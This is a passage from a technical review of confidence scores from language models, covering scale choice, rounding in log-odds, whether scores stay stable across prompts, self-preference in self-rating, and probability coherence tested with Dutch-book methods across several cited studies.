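The 0–20 scale had the highest ratio for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, added for this test. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0–100 and 0.70 for 0–5. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Maverick. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point, so the higher ratios weren't simply due to better answers.

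Changing the range in the prompt changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, so the new scores are not just the old ones in different units. A change of unit would keep the scores in the same order, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities is hotter.

Raising the bottom of the range had a larger effect. On the 60–100 scale, where 80 means halfway between no confidence and certainty, the models' scores clustered even more tightly near 100, and the central 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores covered only 3.1% of the range. The efficiency ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference. On the 0–73 scale, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five. On the 3–38 scale, 8.6% to 21.2% of scores fell well outside the range, depending on the model.

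The clustering results seem solid because they closely match other work. The discrimination results need more caution because some of the published figures are inconsistent. In Dai and Wang's data, about 60% of Gemini's wrong answers on the 0–100 scale scored 100, which no right answer can exceed. That limits its AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.64, depending on the dataset, but they report an average of 0.79. The advantage of the 0–20 scale may be real, but its size needs checking.

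### Rounding in log-odds

Rounding introduces little error when a system only averages scores, but far more when it adds their log-odds. Scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 have log-odds of 2.20, 2.94 and 4.60, and a score of 1.00 has infinite log-odds.

If a model rounds its internal estimate to the nearest 0.05, it writes 0.50 for anything between 0.475 and 0.525, a span of 0.20 in log-odds. It writes 0.95 for anything between 0.925 and 0.975, a span of 1.15, and 1.00 for anything above 0.975, a span with no upper limit in log-odds. Most of the scores in Dai and Wang's data were near the top, where rounding loses the most information.

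The scores the models give most often also overstate the evidence. GPT-5.2's 95 has log-odds of 2.94, or odds of 19 to 1, but the answers given that score were 85% accurate, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.73, or about 6 to 1. Gemini's 100 has infinite log-odds, while the 79% accuracy of those answers corresponds to 1.32. A designer can cap the scores, but a cap of 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.60 and a cap of 0.999 gives 6.91, so the choice of cap would set the weight of about two in three of Gemini's answers.

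This also complicates the case for the 0–20 scale, which can be too coarse for Bayesian updating even if it helps with ranking. Its highest score short of certainty is 19, or 0.95, so 99% confidence has to be recorded as either 0.95, with log-odds of 2.94, or 1, with infinite log-odds.

### Comparisons and weighted averages

A system can get finer numbers from a model than the ones the model writes. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of scoring political texts with LLMs. They used 334 survey answers varying in fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements varying in negativity and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings varying in grandstanding. These scores don't measure confidence, but the models face the same task of putting a number on a scale.

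- **Direct scoring** asks for a number from 1 to 9.
- **Pairwise comparison** shows the model two texts and asks which has more of the quality. A statistical model called Bradley-Terry then places all the texts on one line, so that the distance between two texts is the log-odds that one beats the other. If a text wins 73% of the time, it is 1 unit ahead.
- **A token-weighted mean** uses the same prompt as direct scoring, but averages the numbers 1 to 9 by the probability of each token. With 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "6", the score is 7.2.

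Licht and colleagues found that plain direct scoring did worst, because the scores bunched together. Pairwise comparison did better, and the token-weighted mean did best. With Qwen2.5-72B and five worked examples in the prompt, the weighted mean's rank correlations with scores based on human judgments were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66, compared with 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for pairwise comparison.

The order of the two better methods partly reverses when they are judged by how far their scores fall from the human reference scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted mean had a typical error of 0.20 for immigration fear, 0.17 for negativity and 0.29 for grandstanding. Pairwise comparison had smaller errors for immigration fear (0.16) and grandstanding (0.19), but a larger one for negativity (0.19). Pairwise comparison may have had an advantage, since the human reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry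 model.

Scores can also rank items well and still have large errors. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B had a rank correlation of 0.90, almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B's 0.92, but its typical error was 0.25, compared with Qwen's 0.17. Llama's scores bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. Weighting by token probability hardly spread them out, because the model put nearly all the probability on a single number.

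Merdjanovska and colleagues applied the weighting idea to confidence scores, averaging over the possible digits of a score like "95". If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the score is 87 + 4 = 91. This gave at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, compared with at most 12 for the written numbers. The finer scores helped in choosing a threshold. On the sentiment task, the system could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, but the scores were hardly any closer to being probabilities, as calibration error only fell from 0.235 to 0.234.

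Comparing claims in pairs to find which is more likely to be true would have a similar limit. Adding 1 to every claim's position on the scale leaves all the comparisons the same, so the comparisons can't show whether a whole set of claims is likely or unlikely. The result is at best an interval scale, and its unit is uncertain because the log-odds of winning a comparison are not the log-odds of being true.

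Some researchers who use models as raters now assess the order of the scores separately from their level. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) uses rank correlation as its only measure of accuracy, because models tend to give higher scores than human experts. It says users can convert the scores to the human scale by subtracting and multiplying. This works only if the two scales are linearly related, which a rank correlation can't establish. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes that audits of model ratings report the order separately from the average level, the spread and the share of scores that cross each possible threshold.

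Even the order of the steps on a scale needs checking. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined model ratings of texts for qualities such as insult and violence, and found some scales with steps out of order. On such a scale, the point where ratings change from 2 to 3 might lie below the point where they change from 1 to 2. Steps were out of order on scales where the models agreed well with one another, so agreement between models doesn't show that their scale works.

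### Scales between ordinal and interval

Larroulet Philippi objects to the strict view that any scale that is not interval must be ordinal, and that averages on it therefore should not be compared. Knowing only the order means knowing nothing about the sizes of the gaps, and researchers usually know something about them. Mohs, for example, believed that the gaps on his hardness scale were roughly similar except for the last one, and later measurements largely confirmed this. Narens and Luce, who present the standard theory, also concede that it is unclear when invariance under permissible changes of scale is the right test of meaning.

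Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, compares two groups of minerals, one with hardness 1, 2, 3 and 8 and the other with 2, 2, 3 and 3. Removing a 2 and a 3 from each group leaves 1 and 8 to compare with 2 and 3. The first group is harder on average if the step from 3 to 8 is larger than the step from 1 to 2, even if the steps on the scale are not all equal. A researcher doesn't have to be certain about this. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and she is 80% confident that the step from 3 to 8 is larger, she should be 80% confident that the first group is harder.

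The same reasoning applies to claims A and B. B has the higher average if the step from 0.60 to 0.95 is worth more than the step from 0.30 to 0.60. At face value these steps are 0.35 and 0.30, so a small distortion can reverse the result, as the square root did. If B's lower score were 0.55 instead of 0.30, the steps would be 0.35 and 0.05. To reverse the result, a distortion would then have to stretch the lower step more than sevenfold relative to the upper one, and a designer might well be able to rule that out.

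Knowing the general shape of the distortion can also help. Suppose a designer has reason to think that equal steps count for less toward the top of the scale, as they do after taking square roots. Then A, with two scores of 0.60, ranks above a claim with 0.90 and 0.25 under any curve of this shape, because A's scores have the higher average and no spread, and such curves always penalize spread. Without that knowledge, either claim could rank higher, since squaring the scores would make the other claim rank first.

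Statistical models can estimate the gaps between scores from data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model for ratings of AI systems. In this model, the log-odds that a rater gives a score of 4 rather than 3 equal the system's ability minus the item's difficulty, the rater's severity, and a threshold for that step. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. For confidence scores, a record of how often answers at each score were right would give more direct information about the gaps.

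Designers would need this information for each model. Larroulet Philippi notes that people may space the points on the same scale differently, but that this biases a comparison only when the spacing differs systematically between the groups. The spacing appears to differ systematically between language models, since Gemini's 100s were as accurate as Maverick's 90s.

Under the intermediate view, a system could compare average model scores to decide which claims a human should check first, as long as the designer can put limits on how uneven the gaps are. It could not treat the average of 0.625 as a 62.5% chance that a claim is true, or multiply the odds implied by two scores. Those calculations depend on the exact level of each number, so the designer would first have to recalibrate the scores against known outcomes.

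## How much the score depends on the way it is obtained

A record of past outcomes helps only if later scores relate to accuracy in the same way as the recorded ones. Suppose a designer finds that answers scored at 0.95 were right 85% of the time, and then edits the prompt. If the same answers now get 0.80, the old record gives the wrong correction. The designer needs invariance, which means that the same claim, judged on the same evidence, gets the same score however the system asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of verbalized scores use a single prompt template, which means they rely on invariance without testing it.

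Invariance by itself is weak evidence that a score is meaningful, since a model that gives every claim 0.95 is perfectly invariant. The score should also respond to changes that matter, such as replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

### What averaging can fix

Some variation between scores is random, so repeated ratings of one answer differ. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude's repeated ratings on the same question had a typical standard deviation of 0.021 on one hard exam (MMLU-Pro) and 0.127 on another (GPQA). Averaging reduces this variation. With a standard deviation of 0.127, the mean of 16 ratings has a standard error of about 0.03.

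Repeating a prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. Suppose a claim scores 0.70 on average under one wording and 0.85 under an equivalent one. The average of a thousand repeats of the first wording will be very close to 0.70, and those repeats will give no evidence that the second wording produces a higher score.

A designer can also average over wordings by writing many paraphrases of the same request in the same format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats such paraphrases as a random sample, so their effect shrinks as the sample grows. Collecting more data from the same set-up doesn't shrink the effects of the model, the temperature or the scoring method. The designer has to vary those to measure their effects.

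### One answer in several contexts

Kim and Kang measured how much a token score depends on the text before the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question datasets, 20 combinations in all. Each model answered the usual prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability. They then placed the same answer after different texts and recomputed the token score each time, keeping the verbalized score and the correctness label fixed.

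The three main contexts were a bare question, a version with the word "Answer:" moved into the model's reply, and the original prompt. Another context added only an instruction to give a short guess.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone, with a reply that starts "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, with a reply that starts "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
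| Original prompt, with a reply that starts "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The two prompts rank the answers differently, so 0.149 and 0.732 cannot be the same judgment on two scales. A change of scale would have kept the answers in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. But a correct answer outscored a wrong one in about 57 of 100 random pairs after the bare question, and in about 76 with the original prompt. At least 19 pairs in 100 must therefore have changed order. AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations.

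Calibration error shows the change less clearly, because ECE doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. The average ECE of the token scores was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 in the original prompt, although the mean token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 in the original prompt. If a model is right 45% of the time, a mean score of 0.15 is 0.30 too low and a mean of 0.73 is 0.28 too high, so very different sets of scores can have almost the same error.

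This matters for the question of whether verbalized or token scores are better, on which published studies disagree. When the token score was read after the bare question, the calibration errors of the two kinds of score differed by an average of 0.304 in absolute value. Switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself. For AUROC, the initial difference averaged 0.145, and the switch changed it by an average of 0.189. Under each metric, the switch reversed which kind of score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, by more than sampling error would explain.

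Most of the change came from the instruction. Moving "Answer:" into the reply did little, while telling the model to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. In prompts where the reply started with "Guess:", also asking for a probability changed AUROC by only 0.002, though it raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732. The instruction probably mattered because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is right, so the token score partly measures style.

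The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the simplest multiple-choice prompt asked for a single letter, and the calibration comparison moved by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it moved by 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on the other. Size doesn't seem to reduce the shift, which was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

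Recalibration does not carry over between contexts either. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to success rates. When they fitted and tested the curve in the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. When they applied each context's curve to the other context, the Brier score rose to about 0.32 in both directions, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer a score of 0.5. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, was just as bad in one direction but reached about 0.22 in the other.

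Answers also score higher in the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again under a different prompt. In the original prompt, the new answers scored 0.187 lower on average than the original ones. When the answers were scored after the question alone, the two sets scored almost the same. A threshold set using a model's own answers may therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

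### Rewording the request

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found much more stable scores. They tested ten scoring methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They measured robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of a question's scores across prompts, averaged over all questions. Verbalized scores had a robustness of 0.986 across ten wordings of the instruction to answer, and 0.913 across seven wordings of the request for confidence, which included different number ranges and phrases such as "Highly Likely".

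These figures correspond to a typical spread of 0.014 and 0.087 in the score itself and are not correlations. The measure can't go below 0.5, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters reached that minimum when asked which element has the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its confidence was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. The average spread would be 0.014 if just under 3% of questions behaved like this and the scores for the rest never changed.

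Xia and colleagues also found token scores based on the answer's own words to be stable, at about 0.95. This seems to contradict Kim and Kang, though both sets of results can be right if a token score stays stable when the instruction is paraphrased but changes when a bare question becomes a request for a short answer. Xia and colleagues used ten instructions that all asked for a short answer or an answer without explanation, and they scored each answer in the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang changed the kind of instruction and scored answers outside their original prompt.

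In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 questions under two equivalent requests for verbalized confidence, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the order of the scores is fairly stable, but correlation doesn't measure their level. Suppose one wording gives four claims scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The scores correlate perfectly, but a system with a threshold of 0.65 would accept three claims under the first wording and only one under the second. The odds on the strongest claim would also fall from 9:1 to about 2.3:1.

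Scores can also look stable under almost any change of prompt because they are near the top of the scale for every question. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) asked seven small chat models 524 trivia questions, and all seven failed a minimal test of whether their numerical ratings carried information about individual answers.

### Whether the score depends on the answer

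A confidence score should apply to a particular answer, but good results on the usual metrics don't guarantee that it does. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation in which every question has a random difficulty. One of their simulated estimators reports how likely a typical answer to the question is to be right, and ignores the answer given. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which is better than many real methods achieve. But if two models disagree about a question, this estimator gives both answers the same score, so an aggregator can't use it to choose between them.

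Verbalized scores can depend very little on the answer being rated. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B rate different answers to the same question, up to 30 for trivia, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating. For many pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly identical. Models also still gave high ratings when the researchers replaced the answer with blank padding. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to rate right and wrong answers differently, its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.53 to 0.77.

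These results suggest that the stored evaluation Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found just after the answer may be largely an evaluation of the question.

Kim and Kang found that the score depends partly on the answer, so "independent of the answer" is too strong. They placed an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. Correct answers to unrelated questions averaged 0.183, so the ratings do fall for absurd answers. Another model's wrong answers to the same questions averaged 0.761, and the dataset's reference answers averaged 0.821.

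Those averages cover different sets of questions. When Kim and Kang compared a correct answer with a plausible wrong one for the same question, the correct answer scored only 0.056 higher on average. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%.

The spelling or phrasing of a correct answer can affect its confidence score more than its correctness does. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form scored 0.114 higher than the first alternative. Familiarity may explain this, because the main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in only 18%. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative form, correct answers scored 0.019 lower on average than plausible wrong ones. An aggregator that used these scores to choose between two answers could favor the more familiar phrase.

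### Whose answer it seems to be

Chat models receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same multiple-choice option in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and asked how confident the model was that the option was correct.

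Across six open models, an option's score was higher when the option appeared in the model's reply. On a 100-point scale, the average difference was 15.8 points for True/False token scores, 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

The difference in scores is better explained by whether the answer appears to be the model's own than by models choosing the answers they find most likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all four options in both places, so the model had not chosen most of them. Some of the difference might also come from the prompts for percentages, which changed from "your answer" to "the answer". In either case, the score changed while the claim and the evidence stayed the same.

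This matters for systems where models check one another. Suppose model A rates its own answer at 0.9, and model B, given that answer in a user's message, rates it at 0.7. The difference may reflect B's knowledge or only where the answer appeared. Subtracting a standard correction would not remove this ambiguity, because the effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting every answer as if the user had supplied it, which also improved calibration in most of their tests.

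### Pooling scores that don't share a unit

Suppose a system collects two token scores from one model for the same answer, the first after a bare question and the second in the prompt that produced the answer. If both are typical of Kim and Kang's results, they are 0.149 and 0.732, and their average is 0.44. Their log-odds are −1.74 and 1.00, so with an even prior, Bayesian updating would count the first as evidence against the answer and the second as evidence for it, although the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

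Scores from different models raise the same problem. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports that typical token probabilities vary so much between models that picking the answer with the highest raw score systematically favours certain models. The paper corrects for this by subtracting each model's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of that model's scores. A result of 1.5 then means that the answer scored 1.5 standard deviations above that model's mean. This makes scores more comparable across models, but it also removes any difference in average confidence that reflects a difference in accuracy, and the result is no longer a probability.

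Constant differences in level between models don't affect the ranking in some designs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares ratings of the same texts by models from seven providers, though the ratings concern qualities other than confidence. If all seven models rate every text, a model that always rates 0.1 too high raises every average by the same amount, so the order stays the same. The same would be true of confidence scores for claims. The order can change if different claims are scored by different models or with different prompts, or if a model scores some claims too high and others too low.

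It also disappears when a system multiplies scores, as OrLog does. Suppose one museum scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two conditions and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.36 and 0.35, so the first museum ranks higher. If a new prompt lowers all four scores by 0.2, the products become 0.14 and 0.15, and the second museum ranks higher.

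## Whether scores for related claims obey the probability axioms

A model can give contradictory scores to related claims even when the prompt's wording stays the same. OrLog adds and multiplies scores for separate conditions, and a Bayesian formula treats the score for a claim as 1 minus the score for its negation. Both calculations assume that the scores are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. A designer can test this without knowing which claims are true.

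### The axioms and what follows from them

Under the standard axioms of probability, no probability is negative, a claim that is certain to be true has probability 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Every other rule follows from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability. For example, if a medical test has exactly one of three results (positive, negative or inconclusive), the probabilities of those results must sum to 1.

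| Check | Requirement | Scores that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | A claim and its negation sum to 1 | "Positive" 0.7, "not positive" 0.6 |
| Partition | Claims of which exactly one is true sum to 1 | The three results 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | A claim never scores higher than a claim it implies | "Positive" 0.5, "positive or inconclusive" 0.4 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" equals A times B given A | "Positive" 0.5, "over 60, given positive" 0.4, both together 0.3 |

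Checking claims two at a time can miss a violation of the axioms. If each of the three results scores 0.4, every pair sums to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three sum to 1.2, which is more than 1.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that covers all these checks. In the theorem, each score is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and a trader can buy or sell any amount at those prices. The trader can guarantee a profit if and only if no probability distribution fits the scores.

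If the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every outcome. The converse, which is more useful for testing models, is that if no combination guarantees a profit, some distribution fits the scores. *Revealed Rationality* points out that the same scores will then pass any further consistency test.

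Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. They list every outcome that the claims can distinguish. If claim *i* has score pᵢ and the trader stakes bᵢ on it (a negative stake means selling), the profit in outcome *j* is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim *i* is true in that outcome and 0 if it is false. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, then finds the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible, with the absolute stakes summing to no more than 1.

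In one of their least coherent cases, a model gave these probabilities for a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their scores sum to only 0.7833. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, one of the trader's tickets pays a third, which covers the third the trader owes on the ticket sold. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. The trader keeps about 0.011 in every case.

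In general, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest change that makes the scores coherent, measured by the largest change to any one score. Here, raising the two narrow scores by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes the three scores coherent, and no smaller change is enough. For a claim and its negation, the profit is half the amount by which the sum of their scores differs from 1, so scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.15 per unit staked.

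Adding claims to a set can never lower the profit, so figures from different sets of claims are hard to compare. The full test also becomes impractical for large sets. Thirty unrelated claims have over a billion possible outcomes, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set. A developer can check small groups of claims instead, but may miss contradictions that appear only in larger groups, as with the three scores of 0.4.

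### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 100 stock-days, each one stock on one day in late 2025. The prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 claims that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked about each claim in a separate session, so the prompt never included the model's other answers.

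The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models reported scores to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.199. On average, at least one of its 14 scores would have to change by about 20 percentage points for the scores to fit any probability distribution.

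Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. This is probably largely because next-day returns are very hard to predict, which left the models little room to beat one another on accuracy but did not stop each model's forecasts from contradicting one another. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of each range would have a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' results.

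The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score. This doesn't establish that coherence makes a model accurate, because more capable models may be better at both, and several may have seen the actual returns in training. But if the correlation holds in other domains, a developer could use coherence as a rough guide to accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

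Incoherence also rose when the questions covered two stocks or several days. To separate this from the effect of asking more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight claims each. In the linked sets, four joint claims together were equivalent to one of the simpler claims. For example, "stock A falls sharply" is true exactly when A falls sharply and B lands in one of its four ranges. In the other sets, the joint claims were spread over different simple claims. The linked sets gave a higher profit, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. Part of this difference arises because a linked set has an extra equation to satisfy, but probabilistic logic works with exactly this kind of linked claim.

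### Coffee, phone batteries and questions asked together

Andrews and Sarkar then added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt. One note was "I had coffee this morning, by the way," another mentioned a phone battery at 70%, and a third gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the notes increased incoherence significantly. The gut feeling and a note expressing optimism had the largest effects, increasing it about tenfold.

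A number in the prompt could cause this. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.3 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation. If the user's 70% pulls both scores toward 0.7, the first might rise to 0.4 while the second stays at 0.7, making the sum 1.1. The coffee note contains no number, so its effect needs another explanation.

Relevant information did not reliably make the model's scores more coherent either. Giving it the proportion of past returns in each range did, but telling it to calculate the proportions from the data made the scores much less coherent. A news headline about the company also made them less coherent, although a forecaster would normally want to see it.

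Asking about related claims together had the opposite effect. Incoherence fell when each prompt contained a claim and its negation, but rose when each contained two less closely related claims. When one prompt contained all 14 claims, incoherence fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats. Averaging would restore coherence in Goldstein's example of a model with several views, but it can't remove a contradiction that the model repeats every time.

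The encouraging result for the joint prompt has two possible explanations. The model may have a single distribution that it expresses only when it considers all the claims at once. Or it may choose numbers for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten, which gives coherent scores for any four numbers that sum to 1. Either way, the scores can be used together, but their coherence isn't evidence that they are more accurate than the separate ones. Many systems can't use a joint prompt because related claims arrive at different times or there are too many to fit in one prompt.

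### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Researchers found similar contradictions in earlier models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, for instance

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

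None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The models' errors followed the same pattern as people's. Expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero, while those with more plus terms were too high.

A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler predicts this pattern. It assumes that people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and then mix in a prior centered on 0.5. With eight samples and a prior weighted as two more, an underlying probability θ produces an average score of 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying values are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". The average scores are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the expression equals 0.10 instead of zero. The scores for a claim and its negation still sum to 1 on average because their shifts cancel, but the scores for three mutually exclusive claims that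 cover every possibility sum to 1.1 on average.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. GPT-4o generated the claims and their variants, and the researchers filtered the claims and checked the variants by hand. They then tested GPT-4o on 100 of the claims. When asked directly for probabilities, it gave a claim and its negation scores whose sum differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 59% of pairs. In 34% of pairs, it did not give the more specific claim a lower score. The 34% figure overstates the incoherence because the test counted equal scores as failures, although the axioms allow them. Ties are likely when a model mostly uses round numbers.

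GPT-5 did far better in a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They gave it questions about the 2020 US presidential election that 553 people had answered before the vote, such as how likely Trump was to win Ohio. For each person, GPT-5 answered 78 questions in the role of someone with the same age, gender, education and home state. The sum of its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the people. But in 18.8% of cases, it rated two events together as more likely than at least one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy, compared with 58.5% for the people.

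The experiment's design probably explains much of the near-perfect result for complements. For each question, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it estimated Biden's chances in Ohio, it could see its estimate for Trump there if it had already given one. For many of the later questions about two states, it could no longer see the single-state answers, which may be why conjunction errors were much more common. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that a limited memory should have only a minor effect, but they did not vary its length. The complement result therefore resembles the stock-return result from the joint prompt more than the one from separate sessions.

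### A claim and its negation in separate requests

Li and colleagues tested negation more directly, with Jev and an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the question was whether one sentence makes another definitely true, definitely false or neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages from the studies. For each label on each item, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs.

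| Score | Average miss from 1 | Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | Pairs with both scores on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 32 |
| Qwen, verbalized | 0.122 | 11.9% | 57 |
| Qwen, token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 200 |

For every pair counted in the last column, a system that accepts claims scored above 0.5 would either accept both the claim and its negation or reject both. With Qwen's token scores, it would mostly reject both. For the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence makes the second definitely true, Qwen's scores averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". These averages sum to 0.53. Dempster-Shafer theory might treat the missing 0.47 as ignorance, but ordinary probability requires the two scores to sum to 1.

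Qwen's verbalized scores failed less often than Jev's but by larger margins. They took only eight different values, and 70% of the scores were 0.95 or 0.05. A pair made up of those two values either sums to exactly 1 or misses by 0.9, so the failure rate can be low even when some failures are very large.

Several controls suggest that the difference between Jev and Qwen's token scores is real. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, but this noise alone would produce a miss of 0.013. Confident scores might look more coherent because there is little room for error near 0 and 1. To control for this, Li and colleagues kept only the 253 pairs in which both systems gave similar scores to the positive claim. The average miss was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Some negations were double negatives, such as "not contradiction", but removing those labels widened the gap, with averages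 of 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen.

Jev's negation error may partly reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a failure to handle negation in particular, and the test has no control to separate the two. When exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, "not X" means the same as "Y or Z", but Jev's scores for these two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, which is nearly the size of its negation error.

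Jev's errors were larger when more than two claims were involved. Its scores for the three labels, each requested separately, summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent scores must average 0.33 per label, but Jev's averaged 0.38. Its scores for "Y or Z" averaged 0.62 instead of 0.67. The Bayesian sampler would give both averages if every score moved 28% of the way toward 0.5. Jev's scores for "not X" don't fit this explanation, because they averaged 0.67, almost exactly the coherent average.

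Qwen's token scores for the three labels erred in the opposite direction, summing to 0.71. Zhu and Griffiths, who studied verbalized scores, suggested that human-like errors are inherent in models that predict the next word. Their finding may still hold for verbalized scores, but it does not extend to Qwen's token scores.

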